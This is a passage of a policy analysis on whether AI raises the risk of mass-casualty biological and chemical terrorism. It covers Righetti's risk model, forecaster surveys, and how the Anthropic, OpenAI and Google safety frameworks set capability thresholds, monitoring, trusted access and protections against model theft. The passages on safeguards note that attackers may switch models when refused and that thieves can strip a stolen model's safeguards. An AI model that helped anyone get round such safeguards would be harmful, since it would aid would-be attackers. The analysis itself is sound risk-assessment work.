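Neither Juelich nor Anthropic describes a terrorist who used AI to work on a weapon that could kill thousands of people. This is less reassuring if few such cases ever become public. An analyst can estimate the largest number of hidden cases by applying the same 5% cut-off as for groups that tried and failed, assuming that each case has the same, independent chance of becoming public. There could be up to four hidden cases if half of all cases become public, up to 28 if one in ten does, and up to 148 if one in fifty does.

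Boko Haram's history suggests that the public can be slow to learn how terrorists use AI. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. It cited an April report that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, Islamic State trainers had by then been teaching the group for about two years. Intelligence agencies may have known more, but outsiders learned of the training only because a researcher whom former members trusted asked them.

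She might not have heard about a biological project even if one existed. Leaders usually confine such work to a few people, who may not include mid-level commanders. Her interviewees did not mention unconventional weapons, which is good evidence that the group did not routinely use AI for them, but weaker evidence about what its leaders were doing.

The chance of detection also grows as a project advances. If someone asks a chatbot a few questions and loses interest, people outside the company that runs it may never notice. A project with staff, suppliers and a laboratory leaves more traces, although Aum Shinrikyo kept one going for about five years before the police raided it. An attack that killed thousands would be impossible to miss. The lack of a known case is close to proof that no such attack has happened, but it is very weak evidence of how many people have asked a chatbot about one.

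There has also been little time for a case to develop. Anthropic first said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that one of its models gave dangerous help to people with basic training. A group that began work then would have had about a year and a half, which is less time than Aum spent on its unsuccessful attempts.

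## What happens to the risk if capability spreads while intent stays rare?

Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, very few know how, and the two groups hardly overlap. Karnofsky (2024) bases much of his case for AI safeguards on this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. He writes that only a small share of people have the expertise to develop any particular chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer also want to. He cites an estimate given to the US Congress that about 30,000 people, or roughly one in 270,000, could assemble one kind of virus. He adds that the estimate came from someone relatively worried about the risk and that others might put the number lower.

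AI could give more of the people who intend mass-casualty attacks the capability to carry them out, without changing anyone's intent. If a model could advise as well as an expert, every would-be attacker with access to it would have expert help. In the standard equation, P(capability | intent) would rise while P(intent) stayed the same.

Karnofsky did not think the models of 2024 could do this. He also suggested that researchers could test the argument without AI by giving beginners a harmless laboratory task and letting some of them consult a human expert by text message. If the expert could not get them through the work, an AI model of equal skill probably couldn't either.

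Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to start an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is less likely than average to want to start one. AI would break this link by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

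If he is right, the risk would grow faster than the number of capable people. Suppose one in 1,000 adults has the capability, but only one in 10,000 would-be attackers does. If AI raises both shares to one in 100, the number of capable adults grows tenfold and the number of capable attackers grows a hundredfold.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use AI's help. Many violent people are erratic and may lack the patience for months of work. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many violent people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and some ideological terrorists are very patient. He would bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he expects the chances to add up across millions of people and several years. How fast they add up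 depends on how rare the motive is, and he gives no figure for that.

Both men have ties to the industry. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A few people in any large population

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, and thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city. Some would have acted out of ideological hatred or revenge, others as part of an extortion plot or because of delusions, and a few just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too "the apocalyptic residual".

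He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers, provided that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it. If n people are capable and each has an independent chance p of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a capable person acts in a year | 100,000 capable people | 1 million | 100 million |
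| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The top row supports Bostrom, because if one person in 10 million has the motive, at least one of 100 million people with the means almost certainly has it. But in the bottom row, the same 100 million people produce one attack in a thousand years. We can't use the law of large numbers to determine which row describes the real world, so Bostrom's argument depends on whether the motive is common enough to count as "appreciable". His assumption that it is seems plausible for city-destroying bombs that anyone could make in an afternoon, because the motive only has to last that long, but less plausible for a project that takes months.

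Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. The risk also depends on how many attacks must succeed to cause a disaster. Devastating a civilisation with bombs would take hundreds of attacks, but a sufficiently bad epidemic needs to start only once. This is why most of the work on AI and rare intent concerns contagious disease.

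He also expects p to change, because after one such attack everybody would know it was possible. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted the other half of the argument, that technology was making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction.

### Righetti's model

In December 2024, Karnofsky wrote in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a few people were studying how the risk might grow with the number of capable actors, but that none of this work had yet led to an in-depth public report. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, published one in 2025. It covers lone actors and very small groups who deliberately start an epidemic, but not larger organisations, states, chemical weapons or diseases that do not spread.

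The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths

"People" means those with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of these people who could make a known virus in a proper laboratory if nobody stopped them. Operational success is the share of that group who could also do it in the real world. The report's summary tables label this number as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but it is a success rate in the text and the arithmetic. The attempt rate is the share who would put at least a month of work into such a project in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and the last term is the number of deaths in that case.

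Righetti then considers a future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, judges from the security world rate plans that graduates wrote with AI as satisfactory. These are his central estimates, with the AI scenario after the arrow where it differs:

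| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | About two thirds | A quarter to a third | A quarter to a third |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

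For every group, he puts escalation at 20% (range 10% to 40%) and deaths at about 2.5 million, basing the death figure on natural epidemics.

With these inputs, about 89,000 people worldwide are capable today, and 981,000 would be in the AI scenario. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (about once in 670 years) to 1.05% (once in 95). The middle 90% of simulated results range from 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). In another scenario, where AI or other tools also help discover new pathogens, the probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because the epidemics would be worse.

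Before AI, the 150,000 biologists account for about 70% of the risk, even though the other groups contain over a thousand times as many people. With AI, the biologists account for less than a fifth, and the science graduates for more than 60%. A government worried about the present risk would watch insiders, such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters. In the AI scenario, most of the danger comes from people who have never worked in a relevant laboratory, and there are far too many of them to watch.

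It is uncertain whether AI has already passed the two tests. The Active Site trial seemed to rule out a gain of ten percentage points, but it used different tasks and a shorter period. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", whereas Righetti's scenario is an elevenfold increase for a science graduate. Both the trial and Anthropic's measurements used models from about mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's.

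### How often would a capable person try?

The attempt rate multiplies everything else in the model. Halving it for every group cuts the annual probability in the AI scenario from 1.05% to about 0.53% and expected deaths from 14,000 to 7,000. If it is ten times as high, the probability is around 10%.

It is also one of the hardest numbers to estimate. Nearly everybody agrees that the motive is exceptionally rare. Americans commit between 50 and 80 homicides per million people each year, and Righetti's rate for science graduates is around 2,000 times lower. But no terrorist is known to have succeeded with a contagious disease of this kind, so he had to rely on comparisons with other events:

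| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
| --- | --- |
| Past CBRN plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could | About 0.01 |
| Attempts to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Forecasts by experts and superforecasters for science graduates | At most 0.01 to 100 |
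| His own estimate for science graduates | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) |

The highest figure in the table is five million times the lowest. Righetti treats the beliefs as a lower bound and the forecasts as an upper bound, and he suspects that some forecasters misread the question. The first row is based on about two cases in thirty years, and he had to judge for himself whether those plotters would have wanted an epidemic.

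Another difficulty with the comparison with assassinations is that the result depends more on which group of people Righetti counts than on any plausible error in the number of attempts. He divides 32 known attempts since the Second World War by 400 million person-years (one person living for one year is one person-year). Americans have lived nearly 20 billion person-years in that time. Dividing by that total would give a rate about fifty times lower, so he presumably had a much smaller group in mind.

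Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American ricin incidents this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed strongly believed that more than ten people a year in the United States try to use it. If they are right, estimates based on public cases could be thirty times too low. Attempts also cluster in time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so the average over past decades may be a poor guide to the next decade.

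The lack of any known attack of this kind is evidence against high attempt rates but, as with nuclear terrorism, hardly helps to distinguish between low ones. Righetti's baseline implies about a 1% chance each year that a capable lone actor releases a virus, whether or not an epidemic follows. If that had been true for the past twenty years, the chance of seeing no release would be 82%. It would be 12% if attempt rates were ten times higher and 98% if they were ten times lower. Since fewer people had the capability twenty years ago, even the evidence against high rates is weaker than these figures suggest.

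Intent also has to last. Using terrorist case studies and a survey, Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend one month on such a project, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. The experts and forecasters surveyed expected people to give up sooner, with about 5% lasting a year. These figures give some support to Amodei's point about patience. AI that helps only the most persistent people would make little difference to the total, because most would-be attackers would have stopped long before it could help them.

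### Intent does not stay still

Karnofsky's argument works even if nobody's intentions change. Righetti's AI scenario, by contrast, doubles the attempt rate for both science graduates and everyone else, because he reasons that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances.

Only about half of the increase in risk comes from capability alone, and the rest depends on the assumption that attempt rates double. If attempt rates do not double and the other central estimates for each group stay the same, the annual probability rises from 0.15% to about 0.6% instead of 1.05%.

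In Righetti's calculations, raising capability and intent together increased expected deaths more than raising either alone. When he raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths were below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million (about thirty times his estimate), expected deaths were below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000.

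Righetti and Amodei seem to disagree about how expertise relates to intent. Amodei thinks experts are less likely than other people to want mass deaths. Righetti gives biologists an attempt rate ten times that of science graduates, because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of succeeding. In his AI scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with lower attempt rates.

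Part of the disagreement disappears on a closer look, because Amodei is writing about wanting to attack and Righetti about trying to. A loner may long to kill thousands of people and never start because he has no idea how. In that case the low attempt rate among non-experts is partly a result of their low capability, and it could rise a long way once AI removed the obstacle. Suppose it rose to the biologists' rate of 0.3 per million. With 981,000 capable people and a 20% chance of escalation, the annual probability would be

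981,000 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 0.20 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

The same AI system could lead to an annual risk of 0.6%, 1% or 6%, depending on how attempts respond to capability. Uplift trials cannot settle this, because their volunteers do not want to attack anyone. Better evidence might come from people the police have already stopped. Investigators could ask them whether they had considered such a weapon and, if so, whether they had rejected it because it seemed too hard or because they did not want it.

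### Second opinions

Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Six were specialists, chosen by Righetti partly for their differing views. They included Gary Ackerman, who helped build the main database of CBRN incidents, and Kathleen Vogel, an academic who has written on whether the biological threat is a "phantom menace". The other five were superforecasters. Righetti advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. They could depart from the model's answer if they thought it was wrong.

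The reviewers' median estimate of the annual probability rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000. These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers disagreed sharply on some of the inputs, with one reviewer's entire range lying above another's. The specialists expected AI to create 350,000 capable people, compared with Righetti's 981,000. Superforecasters thought science graduates would attempt attacks about three times as often as Righetti expected.

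The reviewers had read a draft containing his figures, and people tend to stay close to the first number they see. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey that avoided this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

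| Source of estimate | Annual probability before | With more capable AI | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| His eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| The six specialists among them | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 times |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |

The figure in the last row comes from a different question. It should be higher because it covers any human-caused epidemic, whereas Righetti counts only those that lone actors or very small groups start on purpose. But it should also be lower because it requires ten times as many deaths. The two groups of respondents also imagined different AI systems. Given these differences, it is partly a coincidence that the numbers are so close.

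The estimates are also not independent. Righetti helped to write the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of his inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute then recommended the superforecasters who reviewed his model, based on their answers to the same survey. The agreement shows that his figures are not unusual among people who study the subject. It is much weaker evidence that the figures are right, because all of these people face the same lack of cases.

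### Guesses, averages and safeguards

Critics can fairly say that a probability of 1.05% looks like a measurement but depends on a guess about intent. General criticisms of multiplying factors together also apply, although Righetti addresses one by estimating operational success only among people who had already succeeded in the laboratory.

He defends the estimates by arguing that officials have to decide something, and that a bad number anyone can inspect is more useful than a vague warning. Readers can put their own assumptions into an online version of the model. The comparison between the two scenarios is also more reliable than either figure. If every attempt rate is ten times too high, the estimates fall to 0.015% and 0.1%, but the risk still rises sevenfold. Similarly, someone who thinks intent is extremely rare will give low figures for both scenarios, so the overlap between the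 two 90% intervals does not mean that AI might make no difference. The sevenfold increase would be wrong if AI affected the attempt rate differently than he assumes.

Whether the absolute figure matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two safeguards may need only the relative change in risk. But a government comparing bioterrorism with natural epidemics needs to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% a year, and there is too little evidence on intent to determine which. Righetti thinks agencies with access to secret information may be able to make a better estimate.

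Carpenter and colleagues worry most about harms that nobody has thought of. Their deeper objection is that when the possible outcomes are unknown, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". They use Karnofsky's example of an AI-assisted biological weapon and ask what such a weapon would look like. Righetti largely avoids this problem by defining one scenario narrowly enough to estimate, so his 1.05% is not the total risk that AI will help someone cause mass deaths. A reader who treats it as the total will underestimate the danger, even if the estimate is accurate.

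Righetti's headline death tolls may also be too low for how people are likely to use them. They are medians, so half of his simulations gave higher figures, some vastly higher. The standard formula for risk uses the average, which those extreme results raise. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as the published intervals suggest, the average is about four times the median. That would mean around 8,000 deaths a year before AI and nearly 60,000 with it. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths between his two medians at about $100 billion a year, and using averages would raise that to more than $400 billion. But the average depends heavily on the most extreme simulations, which combine a high attempt rate with a terrible epidemic and are the least trustworthy.

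The estimates for the AI scenario also assume no new safeguards. This makes them a poor forecast, because developers already restrict what their models will discuss, and governments could tighten controls on materials. Karnofsky similarly qualifies his own argument, noting that with strict enough controls, even expert advice might not be enough to make a weapon. Righetti left out new safeguards to show how much they could be worth. A safeguard that prevented half of the increase in his scenario would save about 6,000 lives a year by his median estimates.

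A safeguard that stops half of all would-be attackers may not prevent half of the increase in risk. Casual users are the easiest to stop, and by Righetti's estimates, two thirds of those who put in a month of effort would give up before three months even without the safeguard. Most of the danger comes from the few who would keep going, and they are the most likely to look for another AI model when one refuses.

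## How do AI companies and governments use these variables in their rules?

Before releasing a model, a developer must choose safeguards without knowing who will misuse the model or whether anyone will try. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for this decision. The rules set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards, and each threshold describes an imagined attacker.

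The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was replacing it. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

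### The imagined attackers

| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, testing of safeguards, protection against theft |
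| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | Replaces one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release; security during development |
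| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or no one if the model can do the work itself | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Assesses the remaining risk before release |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Adds expected harm on a severe scale | Also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

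Anthropic and OpenAI mainly classify attackers by training, while Google classifies them by resources. An expert working alone with a known agent, like Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, fits neither of OpenAI's thresholds, because one concerns novices and the other concerns experts who create something new. Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap. Google's would include Ivins, since he had skill but no large organisation behind him.

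The gap may not matter much in practice, because once a model can guide a novice, the company applies safeguards to all ordinary users, including experts. It would matter if AI became very useful to experts well before it was useful to novices. There was a faint hint of this in OpenAI's 2024 trial, where the experts seemed to gain more than the students.

None of the current thresholds specifically covers a state programme. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced states in March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), but its current table has one for a well-funded team instead. Anthropic says it chose a team that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". That choice is partly a judgement about intent, because it depends on which kinds of team might want a mass-casualty weapon. Few known terrorist groups have come close to fitting the description. Aum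 Shinrikyo had the money, but the head of its biological programme had not finished his postgraduate studies.

The companies also differ on which weapons they cover. Google has one set of levels for all four CBRN types. Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI covers the same two but prioritises biological tests and treats the results as a guide to both. Its work on nuclear and radiological risks is limited to research, and it prioritises nuclear risks because it thinks they are probably much more severe. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain.

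OpenAI's list depends partly on what the company can measure. Amazon's study of non-experts confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for these weapons, which may be sensible because a radiological attack is unlikely to kill thousands of people.

The thresholds also concern far worse attacks than any terrorist has carried out with CBRN weapons. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. All the attacks in Binder's database together are known to have killed only hundreds of people. Google's tracked level, which it introduced in April 2026 for lesser harms, is the closest to what terrorists have done.

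### How much help is too much?

None of the three companies gives a number for how much help crosses the line. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. With Righetti's figures, the difference is enormous. He counts 20 million science and engineering graduates with enough money, and in his AI scenario expects 0.06 attempts a year per million capable people in this group. If AI enabled 0.01% of them, there would be

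2,000 × 0.06/1,000,000 = 0.00012 attempts a year,

or about one every 8,000 years. If it enabled all of them, there would be 1.2 attempts a year. A policy that allows for both readings leaves the real decision to whoever applies it.

The companies also have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic appears to use the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for new weapons. A fixed baseline prevents a company from approving a series of small increases that add up to a large one. If five successive models each raise a beginner's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each increase looks minor, but the total is 1.1⁵ − 1, or 61%.

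OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also consider what their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. Google treats the existence of similar, less protected models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

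The reasoning is sound for any one company, because refusing to help achieves little if the user can get equally good help from another model. But two companies can each correctly conclude that their own model adds little because the other's is available, even though the risk would fall if both tightened their safeguards. Google acknowledges that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

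### Why the tests measure capability

When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it was worried about how much its best model could help people with basic training "if they were to try" to develop mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic took intent as given and made no claim about how many people would try.

A simplified version of the risk calculation shows what the tests leave out:

extra risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm

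Capability tests give evidence about the part in brackets. They don't measure the number of attempts, so a model's results would be the same whether there was one attempt a year or one a century.

Developers have good practical reasons to focus on what a model can do rather than on what its users intend. They can test a model repeatedly before release, but they cannot question future users, and anyone planning mass murder would lie about it. A company can also change what its model will do, while it has almost no influence over who wants to kill thousands of people. Intent may also change after release, and although a company can withdraw an online service, it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

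OpenAI made measurability one of five conditions for tracking a risk closely. It tests versions of the model that almost never refuse, with the best available software tools, to try to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of it. It treats the result as a minimum because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. But the result could be far too high as an estimate of what a typical misuser would achieve. In the Active Site trial, many people with access to leading models never used features that might have helped them.

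Bale and Ackerman criticize analysts who infer intention from capability, but this criticism only partly applies to AI developers. Intelligence analysts have to judge intent because they are supposed to say which attacks are likely. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard can reasonably do so without knowing how many people intend to carry out an attack, provided the safeguard would impose little burden and an attack would be disastrous.

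Filters turn away legitimate biologists as well as attackers, and a delayed release may hold up useful research. If these drawbacks are large, whether the safeguards are justified depends partly on how many attacks people attempt, which a capability threshold does not measure. A threshold is also a poor forecast of attacks. People who take crossing it to mean that an attack is now likely are making the mistake that Bale and Ackerman described.

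Google comes closest to including intent. Its critical level refers to expected harm, which by definition depends on how likely an attack is. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, says the company built its scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. The report calls the estimates of harm "highly uncertain" for lack of data and says Google used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

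When Google judges whether its safeguards are strong enough, it may also consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If attempts appear rare, the safeguards would not have to be as strong. This is the closest any of the three policies comes to using an attempt rate, but the record is a weak basis for relaxing safeguards, because few attempts may become known and past attempts involved models that were less useful to an attacker. OpenAI, by contrast, says that new kinds of severe harm may require strong safeguards even if they have never happened.

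### Intent and access in the safeguards

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company also has to consider the intent and access of actual users. OpenAI lists three claims it might make to show that a model is safe from malicious users. It can argue that these users will not get dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that nobody with access intends to misuse the model. The first claim depends on limiting capability, the second on detecting signs of intent, and the third on restricting access to people whose intentions the company trusts.

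Monitoring depends on having enough time to notice misuse before it causes mass casualties. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of biology models is a relatively minor worry when a developer can still withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurs. This is plausible for fraud or cyber-attacks, which criminals repeat, but less reassuring for a contagious disease, because the first successful attack could be a large-scale one. The better argument for monitoring is that a weapons project takes months, which gives the company many chances to notice it. Through monitoring, Anthropic found scientists whose work worried it, but could not establish what they intended.

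With identity checks, a company blocks sensitive help for everyone except people it has vetted, rather than looking for a few dangerous people among millions of users. In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge potential partners on their general trustworthiness and whether their purpose was beneficial. Google lists user verification and action against individual accounts among its possible safeguards. When OpenAI proposed trusted access for its ChatGPT Agent, NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company's caution but asked how it would vet researchers without obstructing legitimate work.

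This kind of check establishes who people are and where they work, which is only indirect evidence of their intent. Ivins, an army scientist, would presumably have passed. Vetting therefore gives the most help to people who are already very capable.

Giving access only to approved biologists greatly reduces the risk, mainly because it limits how many people have access. Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million capable biologists. If a company approved 10,000 biologists, all of them capable, and its vetting failed to detect any bad intentions, the expected number of attempts would be 0.003 a year, or about one every 330 years.

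Companies can apply the same idea to a whole model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

None of these controls works if someone steals the model, because a thief can remove its safeguards. Google recommends security designed to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals (also described in Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*). Google reasons that the people who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons have modest resources and are unlikely to be skilled thieves. This assumes that the thief and the attacker are the same person, but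 a more capable group could steal the model for other reasons and then sell or publish it. For the threshold on new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt stricter security that can resist well-staffed attackers.

### What governments do

AI companies control access only to their models. Governments control access to pathogens, nuclear material and laboratories, partly by assessing people's intent. Since 2002 American law has required laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, and the people who handle them to pass a background check. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to tell the government about listed pathogens and lets ministers deny particular people access to those pathogens. Officials can examine these people individually because there are few of them, but a popular chatbot has too many users for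 that.

Both laws long predate chatbots, but AI may make them more important. If advice becomes easy to get, guarded materials will be one of the remaining things an attacker cannot get by asking. Like trusted access, the laws are weak against insiders who already have approval.

Newer laws regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "thousands". OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, including those of the European Union's AI Act. Unlike OpenAI's own policy, it relies on legal thresholds for the amount of computing behind a model. Computing is even easier to measure than capability, but it is less directly related to what an attacker might do.

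Governments also test models, through the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside testing matters because the companies otherwise judge their own products. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, praised the new tracked levels but criticized the policy for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached the threshold for new weapons, but thought the finding relied too heavily on a few experts' subjective assessments.

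Anthropic's current policy is voluntary, but the company thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Governments' main advantage is information about intent. MI5 and its counterparts can investigate suspects, intercept messages and question people they arrest. A developer knows in detail what its model can do and what its own users typed. Combining the two kinds of evidence requires one side to share what it has. Google aims to tell the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. OpenAI would consult the US government about nuclear risks because so much of the information is secret. Both arrangements mostly send information about capability to the government, and neither gives the company a better estimate of how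 many people would attempt an attack.

### Possible and plausible

Arnold and Mauroni think American policy on unconventional weapons focuses on the wrong danger. In August 2026, they complained that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominated the headlines while Russia was using a chemical agent in Ukraine and the Chinese military was rethinking biological warfare. They warn that the United States could be unprepared for an actual attack.

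They see a pattern that goes back decades. They argue that advisers with technical experience guided the discussion of these weapons during the Cold War, but that after September 2001, people from neighbouring or unrelated fields took over and filled the debate with untested scenarios. When no weapons turned up in Iraq, officials lost interest, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop or use them. The government also dismantled much of its expertise. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a series of conferences for officials and technical specialists stopped after 2023.

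Arnold and Mauroni do not expect the government to restore all this soon. They recommend clearer arrangements for working with private companies and researchers, and more use of data on current weapons trends in official decisions.

When a state is already using a weapon, nobody has to guess about its intent, capability or access. With AI-enabled terrorism, capability is uncertain and intent even more so. OpenAI's definition of a "plausible" risk illustrates the problem, because it requires only that it be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Many things that will never happen would meet that definition. OpenAI also applies four other conditions, but none of them covers how many people are likely to attempt an attack.

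The claim that AI scenarios displace other work is harder to support. Two of the three closures happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so alarm about chatbots cannot have caused them. Arnold and Mauroni say the loss of expertise left room for speculation, which suggests that rebuilding the expertise would help more than dropping the subject of AI. Some preparations also help against both dangers, since doctors treating victims of a nerve agent need much the same medicines whoever released it.

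Their criticism also applies more to defence ministries than to AI companies, because a ministry has to divide its attention between states and terrorists. An AI company can do nothing about Russian chemical weapons, but it can decide what information its model gives to strangers.

### Planning for the first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and several co-authors imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and work backwards to its likely causes. They note that developers and government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern, and they ask which decisions could contribute to it.

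Their main policy claim is that specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, at any stage of a model's life, may help bring about the first attack. This claim extends responsibility beyond the company that trains the model. A developer's thresholds do little if another business distributes the model without the safeguards or a government fails to act on what it knows.

The paper also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might occur. This partly answers Arnold and Mauroni's complaint about untested scenarios, because Casper and his colleagues committed to their predictions in advance. Lugar's experts instead estimated whether an attack would happen within a given period. The paper's predictions can't be tested until an attack occurs, so years without one won't count against them.

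A single attack would test all nine predictions at once, but the result might be hard to interpret. If each prediction independently had a 50% chance of coming true by luck, the chance of getting at least seven right would be 46/512, or 9%. The real predictions are unlikely to be independent, since they all describe the same event, and some may have been much more likely to come true than others. The first major attack could also be a cyber-attack that kills nobody, which would provide little evidence about whether AI helps people who want to cause mass deaths.

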